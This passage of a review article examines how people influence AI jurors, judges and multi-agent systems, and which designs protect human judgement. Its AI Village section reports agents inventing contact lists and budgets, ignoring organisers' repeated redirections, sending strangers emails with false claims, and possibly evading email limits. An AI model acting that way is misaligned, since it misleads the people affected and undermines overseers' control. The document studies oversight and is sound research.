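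In a second comparison, Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, had hundreds of people rate how incriminating four pieces of evidence were, from 0 to 10. They then asked models to answer as jurors with the same demographic profiles. GPT-4.1's ratings differed from the human ratings by 2.5 points on average, Gemini 2.5's by 2.9 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 3.4. Giving the human average every time would have produced an average error of only 2.0. Claude usually rated the evidence as weaker than people did, and Gemini rated it as somewhat stronger. Although people's ratings aren't necessarily correct, these errors make it hard to treat an AI juror as a stand-in for a particular kind of citizen.

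### Can a personal appeal change an AI juror's verdict?

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested whether defendants' own words affect AI jurors. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 contested criminal cases, emotional statements for the defendants, and 12 juror profiles ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. A practising lawyer checked the cases. Twenty models each played every juror, with and without the defendant's statement. Wu scored each verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15, based on the seriousness of the offence.

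Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same. Fifteen of the 20 models became harsher on average, though no model's average moved by more than about 0.6 points. Some AI jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. But GPT-5.5, for example, became milder in 8.8% of cases and harsher in 9.0%, and some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Running each case twice without a statement would have shown how much the verdicts vary on their own.

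A match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics mattered more consistently than emotion or remorse. One GPT-5 mini juror with a mother's profile found a defendant's fear for her baby credible "as a mother". Jurors with conservative profiles also gave harsher verdicts than those with liberal ones. Whoever writes the profiles can therefore shift the verdict before a human juror speaks.

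A human juror who appealed to sympathy would probably change few AI votes and might make some harsher. But Wu's jurors heard from a defendant with an obvious interest in the outcome, and they never deliberated. They might respond differently to a fellow juror who pointed out a gap in the evidence.

Sympathy similarly seems to have little effect on language models when they act as judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. How sympathetic the defendant seemed influenced the judges, while GPT-4o followed precedent, much as law students had. A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), reports the same pattern for other leading models. So people and models may well decide cases on different considerations, which is what makes an extra vote useful. But a judge's sympathy isn't clearly a mistake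 in the way a missed diagnosis is. The law treats it as irrelevant in this appeal, yet some people value juries because they can show mercy.

Consistency also doesn't prove that a sentence is right. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that models' sentences were closer to the judges' average sentence than the individual judges' were, and suggested that models can be more accurate. But a model that imitates the average does well on this test even if the average sentence is too harsh.

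### Judges who receive an algorithm's advice

The best experiments on giving advice to real judges tested the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system used in dozens of US jurisdictions. It is much simpler than a language model. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to calculate risk scores, and local rules turn these scores into a recommendation on release and bail.

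In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from a trial in four Utah counties. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the assessment, and judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. The researchers also had the recommendations that judges did not see, so they could tell how often judges would have agreed with the recommendations without seeing them.

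Judges' decisions matched the system's recommendation in about 42% of cases when they could not see the assessment and about 48% when they could. Of the defendants whom the system recommended releasing without cash bail, judges released 20% when the recommendation was hidden and 28% when it was visible. The advice had an effect, but judges still rejected most recommendations to release.

It is harder to say whether they were right to. If a judge sets cash bail and the defendant is not arrested again, the bail may have prevented a crime, or it may have been unnecessary. Nobody sees what the same person would have done under the other decision, so simply comparing rearrest rates can't show how many changes helped and how many did harm.

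An earlier trial in Wisconsin found an effect of about the same size. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often (standard error 2.0), according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). When they disagreed, the system tended to be harsher than the judges, whereas in Utah the judges were generally harsher.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review this research in *Man and Machine* (2026) and find at most modest effects on judges' decisions. In the Wisconsin trial, judges followed about 70% of the recommendations they saw, but most of that agreement would have happened without the advice. Their error rates did not change significantly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign of over-reliance, partly because judges often override the advice. Their conclusion seems fair for these tools, but an unchanged error rate could also mean that helpful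 and harmful changes cancelled out.

Leaving the final decision to a human doesn't necessarily remove bias either. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, where judges saw risk scores. When an alternative to jail was recommended, low-risk offenders were 16% more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes and 6% more likely for larceny, but racial bias persisted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in another sentencing study, when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Neither study was a randomised trial, so unrecorded differences between cases may partly explain the results.

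Judges have also begun to use language models. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to three groups. The first received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Judges with the targeted training were more likely to adopt the assistant and used it more. Only about a quarter of the judges had used a language model before, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

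*Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (Telkom University, 2026) reports that the median district resolved 6.3% more cases after 487 judges completed the training programme, and that appeals fell slightly. The researchers also had GPT-5-mini compare judgments each judge wrote before and after training. It rated the later one better 59% of the time, though it may be biased towards prose that another language model helped to write. These figures concern speed and writing, and don't show how often the assistant changed a judge's mind or whether it was right when it did.

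### The parole experiment

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning about an AI's racial bias makes people's parole decisions fairer. The 48 participants were members of the US public, half of them Black and half White. Each person granted or denied parole to candidates based on real criminal records, after seeing details such as age, race and previous crimes. Everyone decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed bias. The order of the three conditions varied.

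The AI was imaginary, and its recommendations were right exactly half the time, so they contained no useful information. The bias charts came from random numbers. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions.

In this design, people who ignored the recommendations would have agreed with about 50% of them, but participants agreed with 58.9%. We would expect this result if the advice reversed about 18% of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it. When shown the bias chart, participants agreed with 56.6% of the recommendations. The difference was not significant, so the warning did not measurably reduce automation bias.

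Daish and colleagues report that it did reduce unfairness. For each participant, they calculated the gap in accuracy between decisions about Black and White candidates, ignoring its direction. The average gap shrank in each condition, but so did the gap that chance alone would produce, because people made more decisions:

| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap by race | Gap expected from chance alone |
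|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | about 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | about 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | about 14 points |

The last column is calculated for someone who treats both groups alike and gets 60% of decisions right. With only four candidates from each group, one lucky guess changes the gap by 25 points. Chance can account for the whole decline in this measure, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter. The gaps between male and female candidates followed nearly the same pattern. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the charts made anyone fairer. Repeating it with the same number of decisions in every condition would show whether they did.

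### People and AI on one jury

No published experiment appears to have put people and AI systems on the same jury. The closest is a 2026 demonstration for lawyers, described in the magazine For The Defense. A human jury in Nashville deliberated on a fictitious civil case while scientists from a software company had a panel of AI jurors assess the same material. The two groups did not talk to each other. Triem's appeal-court debates included human opinions, but only as excerpts, so the people quoted could not reply. People did talk with AI judges in Carro and colleagues' mixed rooms, but about the history of technology.

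A person's vote would also have more power on a criminal jury. Most US states require a unanimous verdict, and the judge declares a mistrial if the jurors can't agree. One person could therefore block a verdict that every AI juror supported, which they couldn't do under majority rule.

Suppose the AI jurors would all vote to convict 5 of every 100 innocent defendants and 80 of every 100 guilty ones. A person who judged independently might also vote to convict 2 of those 5 innocent defendants and 64 of those 80 guilty ones. The person would then prevent 3 wrongful convictions and block 16 correct ones. A person who gave in to the group would prevent no wrongful convictions. The pressure to give in could be considerable, because a single holdout would be the only juror preventing a verdict.

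A study of juries that mix people and AI models would have to record every juror's private verdict and confidence before anyone spoke, and again in a secret ballot at the end. To tell helpful changes of verdict from harmful ones, it would need cases with a known answer, such as a staged theft that the researchers had filmed. It would also need all-human and all-AI juries for comparison, and people who reconsidered the evidence alone. Researchers should vary the number of AI jurors and whether people know which jurors are AI. If people watch the witnesses while the models read a transcript, some groups of people should also get only the transcript. Otherwise, a difference in what the jurors saw could look like a difference between human and machine judgement.

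The researchers would have to count mistrials as a separate outcome, since a person can influence a jury without leading it to the right verdict. They would also need to track which testimony the jurors discussed, because a person might keep an important detail in the conversation after the agents had dropped it, even if nobody's vote changed.

### Does a legitimate verdict need human judgement?

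Even an accurate AI jury might lack the right to convict anyone. At the UNC trial, the law professor Eisha Jain argued that jurors draw on their own lives, including how they made decisions at 15. They can also acquit someone the evidence shows is guilty if they think the case should never have come to court. This power, called jury nullification, is a check on the government, and Jain doubted that an AI system would think to use it. Kotzen objected that proof beyond reasonable doubt seems to require someone who has a picture of what happened and either doubts it or doesn't. It is unsettled whether a language model has such a picture.

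There are also legal objections. Jon Guze, a legal fellow at the John Locke Foundation, told Cade that federal and state constitutions guarantee a panel of human beings. Sun and colleagues quote Europe's AI Act, under which judges' final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity".

Kennedy also opposes AI jurors in criminal cases, but offered some counterarguments. Some trials are so long and detailed that people struggle to process all the information, and it may be easier to train bias out of a model than out of a person. Most defendants never get a jury trial because they accept a plea bargain, so the fair comparison may be between an AI trial and no trial. After ten years of taking medical and financial advice from AI, people may also come to see it as a legitimate judge.

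The point about plea bargains is serious, but it holds only if courts can't make human trials more available. The prediction about public opinion is a weaker defence, because people can get used to an unfair procedure. Nullification isn't always admirable, because jurors can nullify out of prejudice as well as mercy.

Adding a person to an AI jury would only partly answer the objection. If the verdict had to be unanimous, one merciful juror could prevent a conviction but not secure an acquittal, and the prosecution might try the case again.

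The public may not demand much scrutiny from the human, though. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people across two experiments to judge sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People saw algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if that person barely examined it. It closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. A court could therefore make AI decisions look fair to many people by adding a reviewer who almost never changes them. If legitimacy depends on reviewers using their own judgement, the court would also need to publish how often they disagree with the AI and what happens when they do.

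## How do people step in when agents work for hours?

People join agents' discussions in projects that run for days or weeks, though these projects aren't controlled experiments. The longest public record comes from the AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage has run since April 2025. Several agents share a group chat and pursue a goal that the organisers set, such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer, an email account and internet access. The project started with four agents working two hours each weekday. By June 2026 it had more than 15 working eight hours a day, according to the AI Village FAQ.

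The agents can't keep weeks of conversation in context. After every 40 actions, the software prompts an agent to write down what to remember, and the agent continues from those notes and the latest messages. A person's message therefore has a lasting effect only if the agent acts on it soon or copies it into its notes.

### When any viewer could write to the agents

In the early months, anyone watching could post in the agents' chat. The FAQ dates this period to April–August 2025, but the organisers' AI Village review of the year says the chat closed partway through a goal that ended in mid-July. Some viewers helped, for instance by pointing out that an agent had invented the email address it was trying to write to. Others asked for cat videos or a four-day itinerary for Warsaw. AI Village's *Season 1 Recap* says the organisers had to introduce moderation earlier than planned.

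The project's timeline gives dates for several messages and what followed them. It includes AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) and *Create your own merch store*. A language model wrote the summaries, so some details may be wrong.

| Date (2025) | Message | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Organiser: stop looking for a venue and pick a public park | Chose a park |
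| June | Viewers: your 93-person contact list never existed | Kept searching for it |
| 27 June | Viewers: squirrel merchandise is booming (invented) | Designed squirrel products |
| 30 June | Viewer: your shop's name is too long | Opened the shop after more than 75 minutes stuck |
| 1–5 September | Organiser, repeatedly: focus on the debates | Kept documenting supposed bugs |
| 26 December | Organiser: no more unsolicited emails | Stopped sending them |

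The June message about the park ended a search of more than three weeks, in which the agents had sent only eight emails to venues and one of them, OpenAI's o3, had invented a budget. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* reports that o3 immediately picked Dolores Park in San Francisco and that 23 people came to the event on 18 June. The agents might eventually have thought of a park themselves, but they had only eight days left.

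The contact list was o3's invention too. The other agents saved it in their notes, and all four searched for it for four days while several viewers told them it didn't exist. The organisers don't know why only some information sticks. One plausible reason is that each agent could find the list in its own notes and in its colleagues' messages, so the viewers were contradicting what looked like four separate memories. It is also hard to prove by searching that a file doesn't exist, whereas the agent with the overlong shop name could try a shorter one and see it work.

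The agents were open to input from viewers, which allowed one viewer to rescue the shop and others to fill it with squirrels. The agents had no good way to tell useful tips from pranks, so making them more responsive to people would probably have made both more effective.

September's goal was the closest the Village came to a multi-agent debate, with two teams arguing about AI policy and another agent as judge. The agents abandoned it to record software bugs, despite repeated reminders from Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators. They could not reproduce 48% of those bugs, which supported Binksmith's view that many were the agents' own mistakes. After a similar reminder in December, the agents changed course and began building useful tools, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025). Newer models had joined by then, but the goal was also different, so the contrast doesn't show that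 newer agents respond better to reminders.

### An instruction that arrived late

The December emails began when the organisers asked the agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could within a week, and to count only those that the recipient appreciated. The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to strangers. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports 157 acts by Christmas Day, with one confirmed positive response. The wording of the goal, which rewarded quantity, may have influenced the agents more than anything a person wrote later in the week.

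Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied only "Stop." The next day, Binksmith told the agents to send no unsolicited emails, and they ended the campaign. They then started preparing contributions to other people's software projects. Binksmith ruled those out too in a second message, 37 minutes after the first, and the agents stopped again.

We can't tell how much the chat message would have achieved alone, even though this looks like the clearest case of a single message changing what the agents did. The organisers changed the agents' standing instructions on the same day, and the agents had also read the complaints.

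In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) traced one of the emails through the project's logs and argued that agents should not contact strangers without human review. Binksmith replied that the organisers should probably have acted sooner. Weeks earlier, Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails, most containing false claims, to charities and game journalists. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

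Agents must now request approval before they contact real people or post on websites meant for people. An organiser sees the recipient and the text, and approves the request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. Replies to people who wrote first are exempt, as are messages to AI systems outside the Village. The rule depends on the agents' cooperation because they control whole computers. Willison pointed out that an agent without an email account could register for one elsewhere.

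### Why the organisers closed the chat

The first agents were so bad at using computers that they needed viewers' help to get anywhere. As newer models became able to work alone, the organisers closed the chat to viewers to be more confident that any strategy was the agents' own. The organisers now send an opening message for each goal and perhaps one to four more in a 20-hour week. They step in when the software breaks or when the agents are understandably confused about their set-up. When agents stray far from the goal, the organisers sometimes step in and sometimes let them continue to see what happens.

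The organisers have also intervened to protect outsiders. They stopped agents that were recruiting people for an experiment from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics approval. They eventually removed o3 after it had spread false information for months.

Two fundraising campaigns come closest to comparing an open chat with a closed one. The agents raised about $2,000 in 2025 with people in the chat, but only $510 in 2026 without them, even though the 2026 models were far more capable. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the fall mainly to a less excited audience, since viewers had been the main donors. The closed chat and the fading novelty of AI agents both reduced that excitement. The 2026 agents also directed most of their appeals at other AI systems. The open chat may therefore have helped more by attracting donors than by improving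 the agents' decisions, though Tekofsky warns against treating the two campaigns as an experiment.

In 2026 the organisers tried starting an intervention and leaving the rest to the agents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had become convinced that a hostile adversary was working through its computer. In an earlier crisis, people had repaired its computer and talked with it until it recovered. This time the organisers asked the other agents to help. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that they talked Gemini out of the belief in nine minutes, and that the correction was still in its notes a week later. Unlike with the contact list, the other agents didn't share the belief, so they could challenge it instead of confirming it. Gemini started working on its goals again, but it was no better at them and now blamed its misclicks on bugs.

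### From approving each step to interrupting

In the Village, a handful of organisers oversee many agents. At work, people more often supervise their own agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users do this with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can set it to run all actions without asking. They can also interrupt it while it works.

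| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. For automatic approval, "new" users had fewer than 50 sessions and "experienced" users had about 750. For interruptions, "new" users had completed around 10.

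People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, so the company added a mode in which the agent presents its whole plan and the user edits and approves it before work begins.

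Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. If automatic approval leads to longer turns, users have more time to interrupt each one, so the interruption rate could rise even if nobody watches more closely. About 91% of experienced users' turns still run without interruption, which could mean that the user was watching and satisfied or that the user was away.

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. By January 2026, only one turn in a thousand lasted 45 minutes or more, though the cutoff for the longest one in a thousand had been under 25 minutes about three months earlier. These figures come from one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have become much more capable since then.

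Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. That may be right, but the company sells the agent and benefits when people let it run. Its figures also don't show how many mistakes each style of supervision caught.

Comparing the results of interrupted and uninterrupted sessions wouldn't settle this, because users choose when to step in. Suppose an agent working alone completes 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. Users interrupt only on the hard tasks, and their help raises success there to 50%. Interrupted sessions would succeed 50% of the time and the others 90%, so interrupting would look harmful even though it helped. The controlled tests of corrections avoid this problem because the researchers, not the users, decided which cases received a hint. Software could do something similar by pausing at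 random moments and asking the user to look.

When Anthropic staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could explain both changes, so these figures don't show that stepping in less helped.

### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it does so more often than users interrupt it. Users interrupt only slightly more often on complex tasks. So as tasks get harder, a larger share of user involvement starts with a question from the agent.

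Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. It stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13%. When users interrupted, 32% did so to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. (Claude sorted the reasons itself, from 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.)

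When an agent asks a person to choose between approaches, the problem of framing returns because the agent writes the options. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may also ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. For instance, an agent has no reason to stop and ask when it is confident in a wrong answer.

Stepping in is probably easier in a coding session than in a debate. A coding agent works for the user, so an interruption is an instruction. In a debate, a person's message is only one among those of several agents, which may reinforce each other's earlier answers. In a coding session, the user and the agent can also settle some disagreements by running and testing the code. Anthropic expects the move from approval to monitoring to be slower in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

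### Scientists in the agents' meetings

Some research projects are closer to a discussion that a person can join. Researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub built the Virtual Lab, in which a "principal investigator" agent leads a team of specialist agents and a critic. *The Virtual Lab* describes team meetings, where all the agents discuss an agenda, and individual meetings, where one agent works on a task. A human researcher sets the problem and gives feedback. The team meetings had several rounds of discussion but took only 5 to 10 minutes each, according to IndiaAI's *Stanford researchers create virtual lab with AI scientists to automate scientific discovery*.

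The agents designed 92 nanobodies, tiny proteins that work like antibodies, to target the virus that causes COVID-19. More than 90% of them bound to the original variant in laboratory tests, and two showed promise against newer variants. *Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Modeling Amid the Rise of Agentic AI* notes that the researcher wrote 1.3% of the words in the discussions. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* describes this contribution as guidance at key moments.

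A person's share of the words is a poor measure of their influence. Adding a talkative agent would shrink that share without changing what the person achieved, and a short message can redirect everyone, as the one about the park did. A PREreview review of the preprint points out that nobody knows how many of the agents' words were useful. It also notes that the person went beyond high-level advice and had to fix errors, including basic problems with reading and writing files. People also carried out the laboratory experiments.

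The nanobody tests show that the people and agents together produced something that worked. They can't show what the researcher's comments added, because nobody compared the meetings with the same meetings held without those comments. The reviewer noted that a comparison with simpler methods, such as using ChatGPT alone, was also missing.

In a newer project, people did much of their work before the agents started. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a laboratory in which agents take the roles of principal investigator, computational researcher, experimentalist and manager. For one investigation, people assembled the apparatus and described what it could do. They also configured and checked a safety agent with preset limits, including maximum voltage and power. A scientist who sets such a limit has to anticipate the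 danger before the experiment begins, but doesn't need to notice a mistake in time or persuade the other agents.

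## Which designs keep the person's judgement independent?

A preset safety limit works because the scientist chooses it before the agents start. People who join a discussion can similarly protect their judgement by committing to an answer before they read anyone else's. The software can also control what they see, when they are asked for input and how much work an objection takes.

The evidence for these measures is patchy. Researchers have tested having the person answer first, forced pauses and easier corrections only with a single AI adviser. They have tested mixing different models mostly on groups of agents, with no person reading the discussion. No experiment seems to have put people into a multi-agent debate and compared what happens with and without one of these measures.

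### Answering before the agents do

If the host writes down 10 before reading three answers of 8, the conflict is hard to overlook. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two puzzles that tend to attract confident wrong answers. One group worked alone, a second could consult ChatGPT from the start, and a third answered alone first and could consult it afterwards. The groups scored 33%, 49% and 67% respectively. The third group got only 38% on its first attempt, so its advantage came after that, when it used about twice as many ChatGPT prompts per person as the second group.

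The experiment suggests that answering first can lead people to make more use of good advice. But because ChatGPT's answers were always right, the experiment can't show whether answering first also protects people from bad advice.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They had 48 doctors and final-year medical students classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that was supposedly 96% accurate. Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's and could then change it. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and none of the last ten.

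Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and answering before seeing the AI's answer did not prevent the fall. In the last block, doctors who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away. The unaided answers of those who answered first were no less accurate than before, but the doctors were less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Only six of the 48 doctors said without prompting that the AI had got worse.

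When the AI is good, it seems to matter less whether people see its answer before or after giving their own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw its analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. But the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

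These trials suggest that having people answer before they get help is more useful for measuring how the help affects their judgement than for protecting that judgement. Schlicker and colleagues needed the doctors' unaided answers to show that the doctors ended up less accurate than they were alone. Answering first also takes little time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it added about a minute to a case that took ten or eleven, and even that difference could be due to chance.

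The form should accept "I don't know" as a first answer. AI advice made that answer rare in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. If the software forces people to guess at the start, nobody can tell whether the advice removed their doubt.

### Hiding votes and names

No published experiment appears to compare secret and open votes in a group of people and agents. The case for secrecy is that both people and agents can be misled by seeing the other's answer.

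The AI system in the trial by Everett and colleagues was supposed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI answered first, but 48% of the time when the doctor answered first. A doctor who finds all three diagnoses on the AI's list may feel reassured, although the AI may only have repeated them. The software should therefore hide the person's first answer from the agents, as well as hiding the agents' answers from the person.

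A design can also hide the agents' names. When Choi and colleagues removed the labels that told an agent which answer was its own, the agent's preference for its peer's answer almost disappeared. Hiding names might similarly stop a host from simply trusting the most famous model, but this is untested.

Secrecy makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a vote. A reasonable compromise is to record every name and vote, and reveal them once everyone has voted.

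### Calling the person only when there is disagreement

A person's vote can change the outcome only when the agents are split, so one way to save people's time is to ask for their vote only in those cases. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a related rule for one AI and up to two people. The first person and the AI answer separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without AI advice.

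Berger and colleagues calculated what the rule would have produced on ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human judgements on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. Nobody used the rule live. It would have been 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. It would also have needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so some of the gain may come from the extra human work.

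The reason for the gain is surprising if automation bias is the main worry:

| When the AI disagreed with the first person | Person who received the AI's advice | Independent second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | Adopted its answer in 34% of cases | Agreed with it in 71% |
| AI was wrong | Rejected its answer in 80% | Rejected it in 47% |

People who had already formed an opinion mostly kept it, whether or not the AI was right. The second person had no earlier opinion to keep, but often made the same mistake as the AI, presumably because some cases mislead both. The rule was therefore about 10 points better than advice when the AI was right and about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the rule is better overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and in these datasets it was right 77% of the time.

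The greater danger is in the cases that never reach a person. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined groups of eight AI-generated answers to medical exam questions. On the MedQA set, all eight answers agreed on 59% of questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. A person called in only for disagreements would see 41 of every 100 questions and miss about eight errors among the other 59. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

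A second check can catch some of these errors by showing the models evidence against their unanimous answer and sending the question to a person if the answer changes. In the researchers' tests, wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, depending on the question set, and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%. On MedQA, a person would review roughly three to five more questions per 100 and find one or two errors. Checking a random tenth of the unanimous answers would add about six questions per 100 and find less than one error on average. A random check is still worth keeping because only it can also find errors that the models repeat whatever evidence they are shown.

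Another option is to let the agents decide when to ask a person, but *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ widely in how readily they do so. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, which are from the same family, had thresholds 38 percentage points apart. Telling models what errors and human reviews cost, and giving them more time to reason, brought their decisions close to the best possible.

Agents can disagree without either having made a mistake. *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans* suggests that when agents reason alike about hate speech but reach different verdicts, the case may depend on values that people also dispute. Nobody can score a person's ruling on such a case as a correction, because it is a decision between those values.

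### Different models, and both sides before the count

A person can learn little from the agents' agreement or disagreement if the agents share blind spots. Giving one model several roles is a weak remedy. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) had copies of a model play an advocate, a subject expert and a sceptic, and measured how closely their errors coincided, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). Across six datasets, the score ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 for the advocate and the expert, and from 0.29 to 0.98 for the advocate and the sceptic.

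Using models from different developers, the usual alternative, helps less than one might hope because they often make the same mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a comparison of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. If that pattern continues, agreement between agents will become less independent as the models improve.

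A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so a person who could recognise the right answer whenever a model proposed it would, in principle, raise the vote's accuracy by about 14 percentage points. That person would need to read the minority's argument, and a display that leads with "13 of 15 agree" gives them little reason to read it.

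The evidence for showing the arguments on each side before the count of agents on each side is indirect. In *More Isn't Always Better*, people switched to a unanimous panel's view far more often than to a divided panel's, so the count clearly matters to them. Carro and colleagues found that reading a two-sided debate could improve people's accuracy. But neither study showed people the same arguments with and without a count.

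Hiding how many agents support each answer removes useful information when the majority is usually right. And when the agents all agree, someone has to invent the opposing case. A model told to argue that case could make a bad answer look credible.

The person also needs a way to reject both sides. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that questions every model gets wrong limit the accuracy of any method that picks among their answers. On one set of science questions, the models almost never all failed on the same question when they chose from a list, but they did when they had to write their own answers. The same limit applies to a person who can only choose between the agents' answers.

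### Effort, pauses and planted errors

The annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that correcting an answer should take no more work than approving it. In a debate, both choices could open the same short text box, so that approving also requires a reason. Approving would then no longer save work, but accepting each good answer would take longer.

Making it easier to object helps little if checking the AI's answer is still hard. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies, with 731 people, in which an AI's explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. For the party host, a link to each venue's price list would probably help more than another paragraph of argument.

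Some designs make people pause and think before they accept an answer, for instance by prompting them to consider why it might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which such prompts reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome.

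Pauses don't always work either. *AI Watchdog* reports that three measures of this kind failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less. Shaw and Nave found that such people also defer to a chatbot more, so the prompts may help least the people who are most likely to defer. In a live debate, people would soon click through a pause before every message without thinking, so a single pause before the final vote seems easier to defend.

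Planted errors can show whether anyone is still checking, though they don't protect a judgement directly. Airport X-ray machines do this by adding fake images of weapons to pictures of luggage. In the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, most doctors failed to notice that an AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong, so counting the planted errors that overseers catch is a better test than asking them whether the system seems reliable.

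The count needs a fair number of trials, because someone who catches 16 of 20 planted errors might have a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The software must also keep planted errors out of the agents' own transcript, or the agents may build on them. If people know that errors are common during tests, they may check more carefully than they normally would. *More Isn't Always Better* used a milder check, which tested whether people had read the advice but not whether they had questioned it. Before continuing, people had to pick out the features each AI had highlighted.

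Withholding the agents' answers on some questions gives another comparison by showing what people do alone, but it can also change how they treat the remaining advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), a single AI adviser skipped some personal finance decisions at random. People who considered themselves experts then accepted more of the advice they did receive, while others tended to accept less. Accepting more was an improvement because all the advice was sound, but it might not be with unreliable agents.

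### One session from first answer to final vote

Suppose the party host uses software that combines these measures, with three agents from different developers. The software first asks the host at how many guests the two venues cost the same. The host writes "10", gives a confidence of 60 out of 100, and notes that the first venue charges extra for food. The agents can't see any of this. They answer separately, and the software records 10, 8 and 8.

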